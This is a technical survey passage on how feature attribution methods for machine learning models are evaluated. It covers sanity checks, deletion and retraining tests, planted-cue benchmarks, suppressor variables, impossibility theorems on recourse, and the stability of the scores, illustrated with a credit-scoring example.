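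Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They also argue that randomizing a layer changes the network less than the test assumes when skip connections carry information around that layer. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the scores for 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with their original values after they randomized a layer.

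A method can also pass because its maps are noisy. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps partly with SSIM, an index of how alike two images look, which depends on the covariance between them. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about 0, so their SSIM score is low and the method passes easily. This favours gradients, which tend to be noisy. When Binder and colleagues instead replaced patches of the image with blurred ones and recorded the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients.

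In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. This reduced the advantage of noisy methods only a little. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The second version replaces the comparison of maps with a measure of how much more disordered a map becomes when all the weights are random. None of the ten attribution methods was consistently best across their networks and datasets.

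The choice of similarity measure still affects results. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized a vision transformer that produces its own attribution maps. The maps before and after were almost identical by cosine similarity (0.963), but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) rank three pixels in opposite orders but have a similarity of 0.99.

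In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's attribution maps showed almost no change on two measures, including rank correlation, after the network's last three layers lost their trained weights, but structural similarity (SSIM) fell to about 0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its tests because of the problems Binder and colleagues found.

### Deleting and inserting features

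A deletion test keeps the model fixed and removes input features in the order of their attributions, highest first, recording the model's score after each step. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. The area under the resulting curve summarizes each test.

For the credit applicant, with f(a, b) = 10a + 20ab and a score of 30, there are only two possible rankings:

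| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then history | 30, 0, 0 | 15 | 0, 10, 30 | 25 |
| History, then income | 30, 10, 0 | 25 | 0, 0, 30 | 15 |

An attribution does best on both tests if it ranks income first. Scores of 29 for income and 1 for history would do exactly as well as 20 and 10, because the tests use only the order. Good results are therefore not evidence that the sizes of the scores mean anything.

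Sarpong and Commey describe two related measures that researchers often use with text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features. With income as the top feature, comprehensiveness for the applicant is 30 and sufficiency is 20, so income is not enough by itself to produce her full score.

The main objection to all these measures is that deletion, like the marginal version of Shapley values, creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Suppose the lender uses a neural network and nobody in its records has a full history but no income. Training didn't constrain the network's score for such a person, so it might be 28 points. Deleting the applicant's income would then lower her score from 30 to 28, and the test would rate income as nearly irrelevant. That rating accurately reflects the network's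 response to the altered input, but the input doesn't match any real applicant.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the replacement for a deleted region matters. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and clear, and deleted patches in four ways. "Black" and "white" were values far outside the range of any real scan. Attention masking prevents the transformer from attending to a patch, so nothing has to fill the gap. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better:

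| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method did about as well as a random order, probably because the strange values disrupted the network wherever they appeared. With attention masking, the differences between methods were large. Gradient Attention Rollout (attention rollout weighted by gradients) and Grad-CAM led in every column, so in this study the choice of replacement mostly affected whether the test could distinguish good methods from bad ones. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) had found more generally that existing deletion tests often did poorly at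 separating real attributions from random maps.

A deletion test can also favour a method because its map is specific to the class being measured. Poolpol and colleagues recorded the network's confidence in one class, and Grad-CAM normally makes a map for one class. When they averaged its maps over all three classes, its area under the deletion curve rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the result for random order. An attention map is the same for every class, so it is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it describes the network.

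Tests on language models face the same problem. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces sentences in the prompt with end-of-text markers and measures how likely the model still is to give its original answer. Its proposed method won all 40 comparisons on two datasets, but a prompt full of these markers is very unusual text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead deletes tokens by blocking attention to them and stops after 20% of the context, which keeps the input closer to normal.

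Blocking attention still doesn't guarantee that a model can handle gaps. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this in its definition of faithfulness. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs with such changes. This is the most direct answer to the objection, but it only helps developers who can decide how to train their model.

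### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network so that it would be tested on the same kind of altered images it was trained on. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image in a dataset, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Many popular methods lowered accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random did.

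Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced this result. When they deleted 90% of the pixels from the images in three datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random. They argue that these results come mostly from flaws in the test.

One problem with ROAR is that it tests a retrained model instead of the one the attribution explains. Suppose a lender's network checks only whether an applicant has a guarantor, but in the lender's records the applicants with a guarantor are the same ones who have collateral. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to the guarantor. If we delete the guarantor column and retrain, the new network will use collateral and lose no accuracy. The attribution would then score badly on ROAR even though it was right about the original network.

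Cai and colleagues particularly emphasize the signs of the attribution scores. ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest attribution scores first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image, and these can be very informative. Suppose a patch of sky raises a network's raw score for "kite" by 1 and its raw score for "parachute" by 3. If these are the only classes and their raw scores were equal before, the patch lowers the probability of "kite" from 50% to 12%. The patch therefore gets a negative attribution for "kite" and stays in the image, and the new network can learn to recognize kites from it.

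Their simplest fix is to delete pixels by the absolute value of their scores. They prefer to reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels, deleting the rest, and measuring how much accuracy remains. They also replace full retraining with brief fine-tuning of only the last layer. This leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the test stays closer to the model under study, and it runs about 100 times faster.

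The new tests give very different results. Cai and colleagues combined them into one number, the area between the accuracy curve for keeping the top pixels and the curve for deleting them. Integrated Gradients scored 72.5 on handwritten digits and about 20 on each of two sets of photographs. The plain gradient scored 26.0 on the digits and slightly less than 0 on the photographs.

Cai and colleagues cite the new tests' ranking of Integrated Gradients first, as theory predicts, as evidence that the tests work. This argument is weak because a faithfulness test is supposed to check whether the method with the better theory is also more faithful. Theory predicted the ranking poorly on SwinT, a larger transformer, where Integrated Gradients scored only 3.3 and a version averaged over noisy inputs scored 30.1.

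Attributions of 0 may mean that the features' effects cancelled along the path from the baseline to the input. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives both features 0, although setting either one to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Shapley values are also 0. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give this answer, because the output is the same at the baseline and the input, and the features are interchangeable. An attribution can therefore satisfy these axioms and still fail a deletion test badly.

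### Planting a known cue

A researcher who plants a cue in the training data knows what a good attribution should highlight. Casper and colleagues (2023) did this with trojans. Creating a trojan means adding a small trigger to some training images and giving them all the same wrong label, so that the network learns to output that label whenever the trigger is present. They ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a standard software library, on images that contained a trigger. For each resulting attribution map, they calculated the average distance from the true mask, which is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

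Most of the methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one almost always failed to beat a blank map of zeros. The exception was occlusion, one of the simplest methods, in a version that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013.

This is a bad result for tools that developers might use to find hidden triggers, but the distance measure makes it look worse than it is. In a 100-pixel image with a 4-pixel trigger, the blank map has a total distance of 4 because it misses the whole trigger. A map that puts 1 on every trigger pixel and 0.1 on every other pixel has a distance of 9.6, more than twice as large, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. But a map that highlights only one trigger pixel and nothing else has a distance of 3, so the blank map isn't hard to beat.

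In later benchmarks with planted cues, attribution methods also highlighted the wrong features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study in which the methods favoured visually striking parts of an image, even when those parts carried no information about the label or had never appeared in training.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tested their method, PatternLocal, on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark that hides shapes like Tetris pieces in noisy images and counts the shapes' pixels as the correct answer. PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods they tested, including when the noise was smooth, so that neighbouring pixels had similar values.

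It is less clear whether the others were wrong. All planted-cue tests assume that the network uses the whole cue and nothing else. But a network might recognize a trigger by one corner, in which case a faithful map would highlight only that corner. In images with smooth noise, a good classifier can use the background near a shape to estimate the noise and subtract it. A faithful map would give credit to those background pixels, but XAI-TRIS would count that as an error.

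### Suppressor variables

Those background pixels are suppressor variables, features that improve a prediction without being associated with the target themselves. Suppose a lender wants to estimate an applicant's pay, z, from her bank statement. The first column is her total deposits, which include money n that she moved from her own savings. The second column lists those transfers separately:

x₁ = z + n

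x₂ = n

If pay and transfers are independent, the best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers z exactly, even though x₂ alone provides no information about z.

All values here are differences from the average, in thousands of dollars. An applicant with z = 3 and n = 5 has deposits of 8 and transfers of 5, and the model correctly returns 3. With the average applicant as the baseline, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all attribute 8 to deposits and −5 to transfers. Transfers get a large score because the model subtracts them.

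Conditional averages shrink this score but don't remove it. If pay and transfers are normally distributed with equal spread, the expected output is 4 for someone who knows only x₁, 0 for someone who knows only x₂, and 3 for someone who knows both. The Shapley value of x₂ is then

½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (3 − 4) = −0.5

A deletion test would confirm that x₂ matters, because setting it to 0 moves the prediction from 3 to 8. ROAR would also confirm this, because a model retrained on deposits alone can explain only half the variance in pay.

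Haufe and colleagues base their argument on examples like this one. People use attributions to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, to discover patterns in data, and to choose what to change in the world. Haufe and colleagues argue that all these uses assume that a high-scoring feature has some statistical association with the target. They call this the statistical association property and list popular methods that lack it, including LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LRP. Deletion tests and ROAR can't expose this problem because they also reward suppressors. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should first define what an explanation is for, then design methods and tests to match.

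In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. Similarly, a high score for sex in a hiring model could mean that the model discriminates, or that it removes the influence of sex from another column.

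*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that various methods could not reject suppressors, but noted that the effect in practice is difficult to estimate and may vary a lot between fields. It recommended running simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

The usual reply is that an attribution should explain the model, not the data. Poolpol and colleagues defend testing explanations on a classifier with only 57% accuracy on the grounds that faithfulness concerns the learned model rather than the underlying task. In the lending example, an attribution of 0 for transfers would misdescribe the model x₁ − x₂. A developer who trusted it and dropped the column would overestimate this applicant's pay by $5,000. Haufe and colleagues partly agree. They say that most attribution methods try to find the features a model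 uses, and that a developer deciding which columns to drop may want to know those features.

PatternLocal is meant to satisfy both sides. It starts from a linear approximation of the model, such as LIME's, and measures how each feature varies with that approximation's output among similar cases. In the lending example, deposits vary with the output but transfers don't, so transfers get 0. Gjølbye and colleagues use the model's output instead of the true label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model. But PatternLocal needs training data and enough similar cases, and the 0 for transfers doesn't predict how the model's output changes when someone edits that column.

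The question "what happens when transfers change" has two meanings. If the applicant really moves another $2,000 from her savings, both columns rise by 2 and the model's estimate stays the same. If a clerk adds 2 to the second column by mistake, the estimate falls by 2. Ordinary attributions describe the effect of changing the second column alone, as the clerk did, while PatternLocal's attribution of 0 happens to fit the real transfer.

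I agree with the reply about what "faithful" means, so suppressors aren't evidence that these methods misdescribe models. But Haufe and colleagues are right that even a faithful attribution can't support many of the conclusions people draw from it. This affects many users, since more than half of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed wanted explanations to help them understand patterns in data.

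### What passing or failing supports

| Test | What a good result supports | What a bad result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Randomizing weights | The attribution depends on what the network learned, unless noise explains the change | Avoiding the method for debugging, if it also fails with other tasks and similarity measures |
| Deletion and insertion | The ranking predicts the effect of removing features in this particular way | The ranking is wrong or the altered inputs confused the model |
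| ROAR | The deleted features held information that the remaining ones can't replace | Very little about the original model |
| Keeping top features and fine-tuning | The top features hold information that the network's existing layers can extract | The ranking missed useful features, or the network can't handle such sparse inputs |
| Planted cue | The method can find this kind of cue in this kind of network | The method missed the cue, if the network really relies on all of it |
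| Benchmark with suppressors | High scores indicate an association with the target | Not using the scores to learn about the data, though they may still be faithful |

Planted-cue tests are the most relevant for a developer hunting for a spurious cue, ideally with planted cues similar to the ones that might be in the data. A weight randomization test takes little compute, so a developer can run it first, but passing it is only a minimum requirement. It makes sense for deletion tests to include a random order and at least two kinds of replacement. If the random order does as well as the real methods, as it did with the black patches in the MRI study, the test can't rank those methods.

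These tests usually score a method by its average performance over many inputs, so a method with excellent results can still be wrong about one person. The credit applicant can't tell from a benchmark whether the attributions of 20 and 10 in her own case are right. To check them, someone would have to run the lender's model on altered versions of her application and compare the results with what the attributions led her to expect.

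## What can and cannot be inferred from attribution scores

People usually read an attribution to learn about inputs other than the one it explains. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise her score, and a developer wants to know whether an image classifier would change its answer without the watermark. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that many popular methods can do no better than random guessing on questions like these. The proof assumes the scores are computed exactly, so taking more samples or smaller steps doesn't help.

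### Two models with the same score

Suppose a lender's model has one feature, x, which is the applicant's number of credit accounts divided by ten. The applicant has ten accounts, so x = 1, and the baseline is 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises with slope 2 until x = 0.75 and then falls with slope −2.

| x | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

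Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and x is the only feature, so any complete method gives x an attribution of 1 in both. Integrated Gradients, for example, gets 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 for model B. But an eleventh account would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

Someone who sees only the attribution has to answer the same way for both models. If they answer "another account helps" with probability p, they are right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p. Their average accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2 for any p, the same as if they ignored the attribution and tossed a coin.

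### What the theorem assumes

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The reader uses the scores to choose between two rival claims about the model, such as "raising x increases the output near this input" and "raising x decreases it". Each claim has a worst case, which is the reader's lowest chance of choosing correctly among the models for which that claim holds. They prove that these two chances add up to at most 1 when the attribution method and the class of models meet the theorem's conditions.

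The method has to be complete and linear, as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are. What the proof needs from linearity is that when a model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Completeness then fixes the score:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

φⱼ = gⱼ(xⱼ) − (average of gⱼ over the baseline)

So the score depends only on gⱼ at the input and its average over the baseline. We can change the rest of gⱼ without changing the score, provided those two numbers stay the same. The scores of the other features don't help us tell the models apart either. If we add 10 × income to both model A and model B, their lists of scores are still identical.

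The class of models has to be rich enough to contain such redrawn functions. Bilodeau and colleagues call this requirement moderate and say that neural networks easily satisfy it. The class of straight lines does not satisfy it, so if the lender could only have used a straight line through 0, a score of 1 at x = 1 would prove that the slope was 1.

Finally, the question has to be local, and the model must be able to compensate outside the neighbourhood. The scores can be used to answer some other questions. Under either model, the applicant would lose 1 point by closing all ten accounts, which matches the attribution of 1. For any model that sums a separate function of each feature, a complete and linear method with a single baseline gives the effect of moving each feature all the way to its baseline value. This fails when the model has joint terms such as 20ab, as the scores of 20 and 10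 for income and history showed.

### Recourse and spurious cues

Recourse means finding something a person can change to get a better decision. The natural way to use attribution scores for this, raising features with positive scores and lowering those with negative scores, can fail, as it does for Model B. The theorem implies that more sophisticated ways of reading the scores can fail too.

The theorem applies to spurious cues as well. Here the rival claims are that the model ignores a feature near the input and that it responds to it. Consider two more models, again with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

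- f(x) = 4x(1 − x) is 0 at both ends, so x scores 0. But the slope at the input is −4, so the model is very sensitive to x there.
- f(x) = min(2x, 1) gives x a score of 1, although the output is flat around the input and small changes to x do nothing.

A low attribution score for a watermark doesn't prove that the classifier ignores it, and a high score doesn't prove that small changes to the watermark would affect the classifier's output.

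Suppressor variables are a separate difficulty, because they arise even in linear models, where the scores do settle how the model behaves.

### Are real models like this?

One objection is that "no better than guessing" describes the worst case. If most models people train look like A, it will usually be good advice to raise a feature with a positive score, even if the class also contains a model like B.

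Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets and trying to infer the networks' behaviour from their attributions. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which compare how often a test detects a behaviour with how often it gives a false alarm. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to it. So the failure also occurs in trained networks, not only in functions built to cause it, though these experiments don't measure how often it happens in, say, a particular bank's model.

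Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, even for some simple polynomials, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. A worse case is f(x) = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the average output, ⅓, as the baseline. SHAP gives x² − ⅓, which is 0.31 at both 0.8 and −0.8, but raising x increases the output at 0.8 and decreases it at −0.8. Over the whole range, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope for half the inputs.

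This limit differs from the one Caraker and colleagues prove for rankings of correlated features, which requires several equally good models. Here there is only one model, and the scores describe it correctly but incompletely.

### Does smoothness help?

Model B has a sharp corner, and one might hope that smooth models behave better. Smoothness alone isn't enough. The function

f(x) = 4x − 3x²

has no corners at all, and it also goes from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input. Its slope at the input is −2, the same as model B's. Limiting the slope doesn't help much either, since model B is never steeper than 2, and Bilodeau and colleagues find that such limits provide no general escape.

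A limit on how fast the slope can change does help. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of x, a score of 1 over this distance guarantees that the slope at the input is at least 1 − β/2. For β below 2, the slope must be positive, so the natural reading of the score is correct. The quadratic above has β = 6, which guarantees only that the slope is at least −2.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out which restrictions are enough to make several kinds of explanation informative. They assume the recipient already knows the model's prediction for one input and the class of functions the model belongs to. An explanation is informative if it lets the recipient rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. They regard this weak requirement as necessary but far from sufficient for a useful explanation.

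| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | Functions with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| Gradient | All polynomials | Polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP with marginal averages | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

Gradients fail even for functions that stay very close to a straight line, because small wiggles can give the gradient any value at the input while barely changing the predictions.

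The result for SHAP is more surprising because SHAP uses outputs far from the input. With marginal averages, however, an applicant's scores depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with hers. If features are continuous, other applicants almost never share an exact value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a tiny separate group and predict anything for them, while her SHAP scores stay the same. A tree with a fixed maximum depth has a limited number of groups, so it cannot do this once there are enough applicants.

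Günther and colleagues prove that, in these unrestricted classes, any finite number of SHAP or gradient explanations is as uninformative as one. This counts against the common practice of averaging many SHAP explanations to understand a whole model. However, the proof only considers whether the recipient can rule out functions with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some functions improbable.

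The restricted classes also include fewer models than their descriptions suggest. Credit models often sum a thousand shallow trees, and such a sum can behave like one very deep tree. For neural networks, some evidence from images is encouraging. Günther and colleagues note that networks trained to resist small malicious input changes often have interpretable gradients, while ordinary networks tend to have noisy ones. They suggest giving recipients information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation.

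Even then, an informative explanation can mislead. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) reproduce their two-feature failure in continuous models with limited slopes. SHAP again gives 0 to the first feature, which determines the output, and all the credit to the second. The second feature's false score, α, can be any number except 0. They also argue that rounding off the corners can make such models differentiable any number of times.

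Their formula shows how a known limit on the model's slope could bound the false score. For a positive α, the steepest slope in the first feature is 1 + 28α, so a false score of 0.5 requires a slope of 15. If we knew that the model was never steeper than 2, the false score in this family could be at most about 0.04. We can infer very little here from knowing only that the slope has some limit.

### Methods outside the theorem

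The theorem doesn't cover SHAP with conditional averages. In that version, a feature's score depends on more than its own part of the model, as when home ownership received half the credit in a model that read only income. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make these scores trustworthy for recourse, since an applicant who bought a home because of them would gain nothing from this model.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. It does distinguish model A, whose slope at the input is 1, from model B, whose slope is −2. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can succeed if the question concerns a small enough neighbourhood. It is hard to know how small the neighbourhood must be. At x = 0.74, model B's gradient is 2, but raising x by 0.1 lowers the output from 1.48 to 1.32 because the output peaks at x = 0.75.

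Occlusion isn't complete in general either, yet it gives x a score of 1 in both models and fails in the same way. The proof uses only models that are sums of separate functions, and for those models occlusion with a fixed baseline gives the same scores as Shapley values. So a method that breaks one of the axioms may still have the problem.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the task. Once someone has said exactly what they want to know about the model, they can often find out by running it on several relevant inputs. The applicant wants to know about an eleventh account, so the lender can run the model once more, at x = 1.1. The output, either 1.1 or 0.8, answers the question. Integrated Gradients would use at least 20 gradient calculations without answering it.

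The number of model evaluations needed rises quickly as questions get broader. In one case that Bilodeau and colleagues work out, the direct approach takes about 20,000 evaluations, and this can grow exponentially with the number of features. Trying ten values of one feature takes ten runs, but trying every combination of ten values for each of six features takes a million, and doing the same for ten features takes ten billion.

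A less demanding question can take much less computation to answer. Suppose the lender asks in what share of similar applications an extra account would help, instead of whether it helps in all of them. Running a random sample of 10,000 applications with and without the extra account gives the share to within about one percentage point, however many features there are. However, the sample could miss a rare combination of features where the extra account does harm.

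Repeated evaluation also needs an assumption about the model, since an arbitrary function could take any value between the tested points. A limit on the slope is enough. If the slope never exceeds 2 and the tests are 0.01 apart, the output at any point between them is within 0.01 of the output at the nearest test. The same limit doesn't let us infer more from the attribution of 1, because model B already satisfies it.

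The remedy has practical limits. The applicant usually can't run the lender's model herself, so she depends on the lender to run it or give her access. Someone also has to know what to ask, and attributions may still help with that. Günther and colleagues accept them as a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where an occasional wrong lead may not be serious. A developer with a thousand features can use the scores to decide which ones to test first. The tests will then expose most of the wrong leads, but they will miss an important feature that scored 0 and so was never tested.

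### Advice that jumps

A lender could run the model many times and use the results to build an attribution intended to always give good advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that, for some models, advice that is always good has to change abruptly between nearly identical people.

Fokkema and colleagues assume that each person can change her features by at most a distance δ and is satisfied if the result reaches some threshold, such as an increase of τ in her score. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a satisfactory point whenever she can reach one. This requirement is weak, because only the attribution's direction matters, any satisfactory point within reach will do, and the attribution can be anything if there is none. They call an attribution robust if it is continuous, so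 a sufficiently small change in the input never makes it jump.

The function f(x) = x² is enough to produce a conflict. Say that people want to raise their score by at least 0.5 and can move x by at most 1:

- Anyone with x below −0.25 can succeed only by lowering x, so the attribution must be negative.
- Anyone with x above 0.25 can succeed only by raising x, so it must be positive.
- Anyone from −0.25 to 0.25 can succeed either way, so it can have either sign but can't be 0.

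A continuous attribution that goes from negative to positive must equal 0 somewhere in between, and an attribution of 0 is useless as advice to a person who has two good options. For example, SmoothGrad gives 2x here, which is continuous and equals 0 at x = 0.

The theorem generalizes this argument to any number of features. It assumes that satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change, that for some pair of outputs, moving from the first to the second is satisfactory but remaining at the first is not, and that people can move along some stretch of inputs longer than δ. Under these assumptions, a continuous model exists for which no attribution method is both robust and recourse sensitive. The result doesn't depend on completeness or linearity, so it applies to every method that returns a single list of scores. It doesn't apply to every model. With a linear classifier,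 for example, everyone can move in the same direction.

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that accepts a profile picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. For one rejected picture, LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score when it treated the person and the background as its two parts. SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and the gradient methods gave every pixel 0. Someone following these scores would have brightened or darkened the whole picture evenly, or left it alone. None of this changes the contrast, so the picture would still have been rejected, whereas darkening only the background would have got it accepted.

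The conflict disappears if the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays in the set. Everyone then has exactly one nearest accepted input, and the direction towards it changes smoothly from person to person. Few realistic models have a convex set of accepted inputs. For example, if the accepted inputs are everything outside a circle, a person at the centre is equally close to every point on the edge, and her neighbours on opposite sides should move in opposite directions to reach their nearest accepted inputs.

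Fokkema and colleagues put recourse before robustness when the two conflict. This seems right, because advice that doesn't work is worse than advice that changes abruptly and confuses people. They also suggest giving people a set of options instead of one list of scores. People with x near 0 in the example could all be told that they can either raise or lower x, and someone with the rejected picture could choose between a darker and a lighter background.

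## Whether attributions stay the same under resampling, small input changes and retraining

A lender that runs its attribution program twice on one application may get two different lists of scores. The scores can also change if a detail of the application changes or the lender retrains its model. Stability is how little an attribution changes in these situations. Two different lists may both be right if the model or the input has changed, but if neither has, at least one list must be inaccurate.

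### Running the same method twice

LIME and KernelSHAP fit their linear formulas to random copies of the input, so the scores vary from run to run. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, proposed two variants, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that also report how uncertain each score is. They treat the model's output on each copy as the linear formula's prediction plus a random error:

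f(z) = Σ φᵢzᵢ + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z)

Here z records which features are present, and π(z) is the weight LIME or KernelSHAP gives the copy. Bayesian statistics gives a 95% credible interval for each score φᵢ. The interval is centered on the score the ordinary method would give for the same copies.

For one defendant in a criminal-justice dataset, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, the defendant's sex clearly ranked first.

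Slack and colleagues also give a rule for how many more copies to draw:

G = 4s² / [π̄ × (W/1.96)²] − S

S is the number of copies so far, s² is the weighted average squared error of the fit, and π̄ is the average weight. W is the largest acceptable distance from a score to the end of its 95% interval. (Slack and colleagues call W the full width, but their formula makes it half.)

In the credit example with equal weights, LIME's best linear formula misses each of the lender's four scores by 5 points, so s² is 25. After 100 copies, the intervals reach about 2 points either side of 20 for income and 10 for history. Narrowing them to half a point takes

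4 × 25 / (0.5/1.96)² − 100 ≈ 1,437

more copies. Someone who only wants to know which feature ranks higher could stop after about 25, when the intervals are roughly 16 to 24 and 6 to 14.

The number of copies needed varies widely between inputs. For images of the handwritten digit 4, Slack and colleagues estimated that it ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the higher levels of precision. A fixed number would be wasteful for some images and too small for others.

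The intervals were fairly accurate. With 100 copies, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained the score from 10,000 copies between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the data, and BayesSHAP's did so between 87.9% and 98.4% of the time. But this only tests whether a short run predicts a long run of the same method. In the credit example, more copies narrow the intervals without reducing the linear formula's 5-point errors. Slack and colleagues report this misfit separately, as the uncertainty of the error term.

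People can also deliberately build models whose attributions mislead, and credible intervals offer no protection against that.

### Changing the input slightly

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels. The network gave the same answers with about the same confidence. But on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels with the highest attribution scores were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This happened with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP.

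A small input change can sharply change a gradient attribution even when the gradients are computed correctly. For the function min(x, 1), moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the output only from 0.99 to 1, but the gradient drops from 1 to 0. The Integrated Gradients attribution with a baseline of 0 changes only from 0.99 to 1, because it accumulates the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. Ghorbani and colleagues found Integrated Gradients the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

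They defend the methods in the same way, arguing that each saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own input and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. This seems right, but it won't reassure a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. The doctor wants to know which tissue matters, and the answer shouldn't depend on a little noise in the scan.

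Researchers disagree about how to measure this kind of stability. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects that tests with small input changes confuse the stability of the attribution with the stability of the model, and proposes comparing inputs for which the model gives similar outputs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes existing measures that divide the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in the input, the network's internal representation or its output. If the input changes by 1%, the output by 10% and the attribution by 20%, the ratio is 20 when dividing by the input change and 2 when dividing by the output change.

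Dividing the change in an attribution by the change in the model's output accounts for models that react strongly to small input changes, but it doesn't separate correct attributions from incorrect ones. For min(x, 1), a small increase in x past 1 can change the gradient by 100% and the output by about 1%. The ratio is then roughly 100, although the gradient is correct before and after the change.

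With LIME and KernelSHAP, tests that slightly change the input also pick up sampling noise, because explaining the changed input takes a new run with new random samples. Slack and colleagues found that their versions of these methods were 53% more stable on average with the same number of altered copies of the input. Their versions calculate the scores in the same way, so the gain probably comes from favouring copies whose outputs the fitted formula predicted with the least certainty.

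### Recording the same input differently

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared two networks that classified the same handwritten digits. The first took pixel values from 0 to 1. For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to compensate. The two networks gave the same output and the same gradient for every digit, but input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline produced different maps for them.

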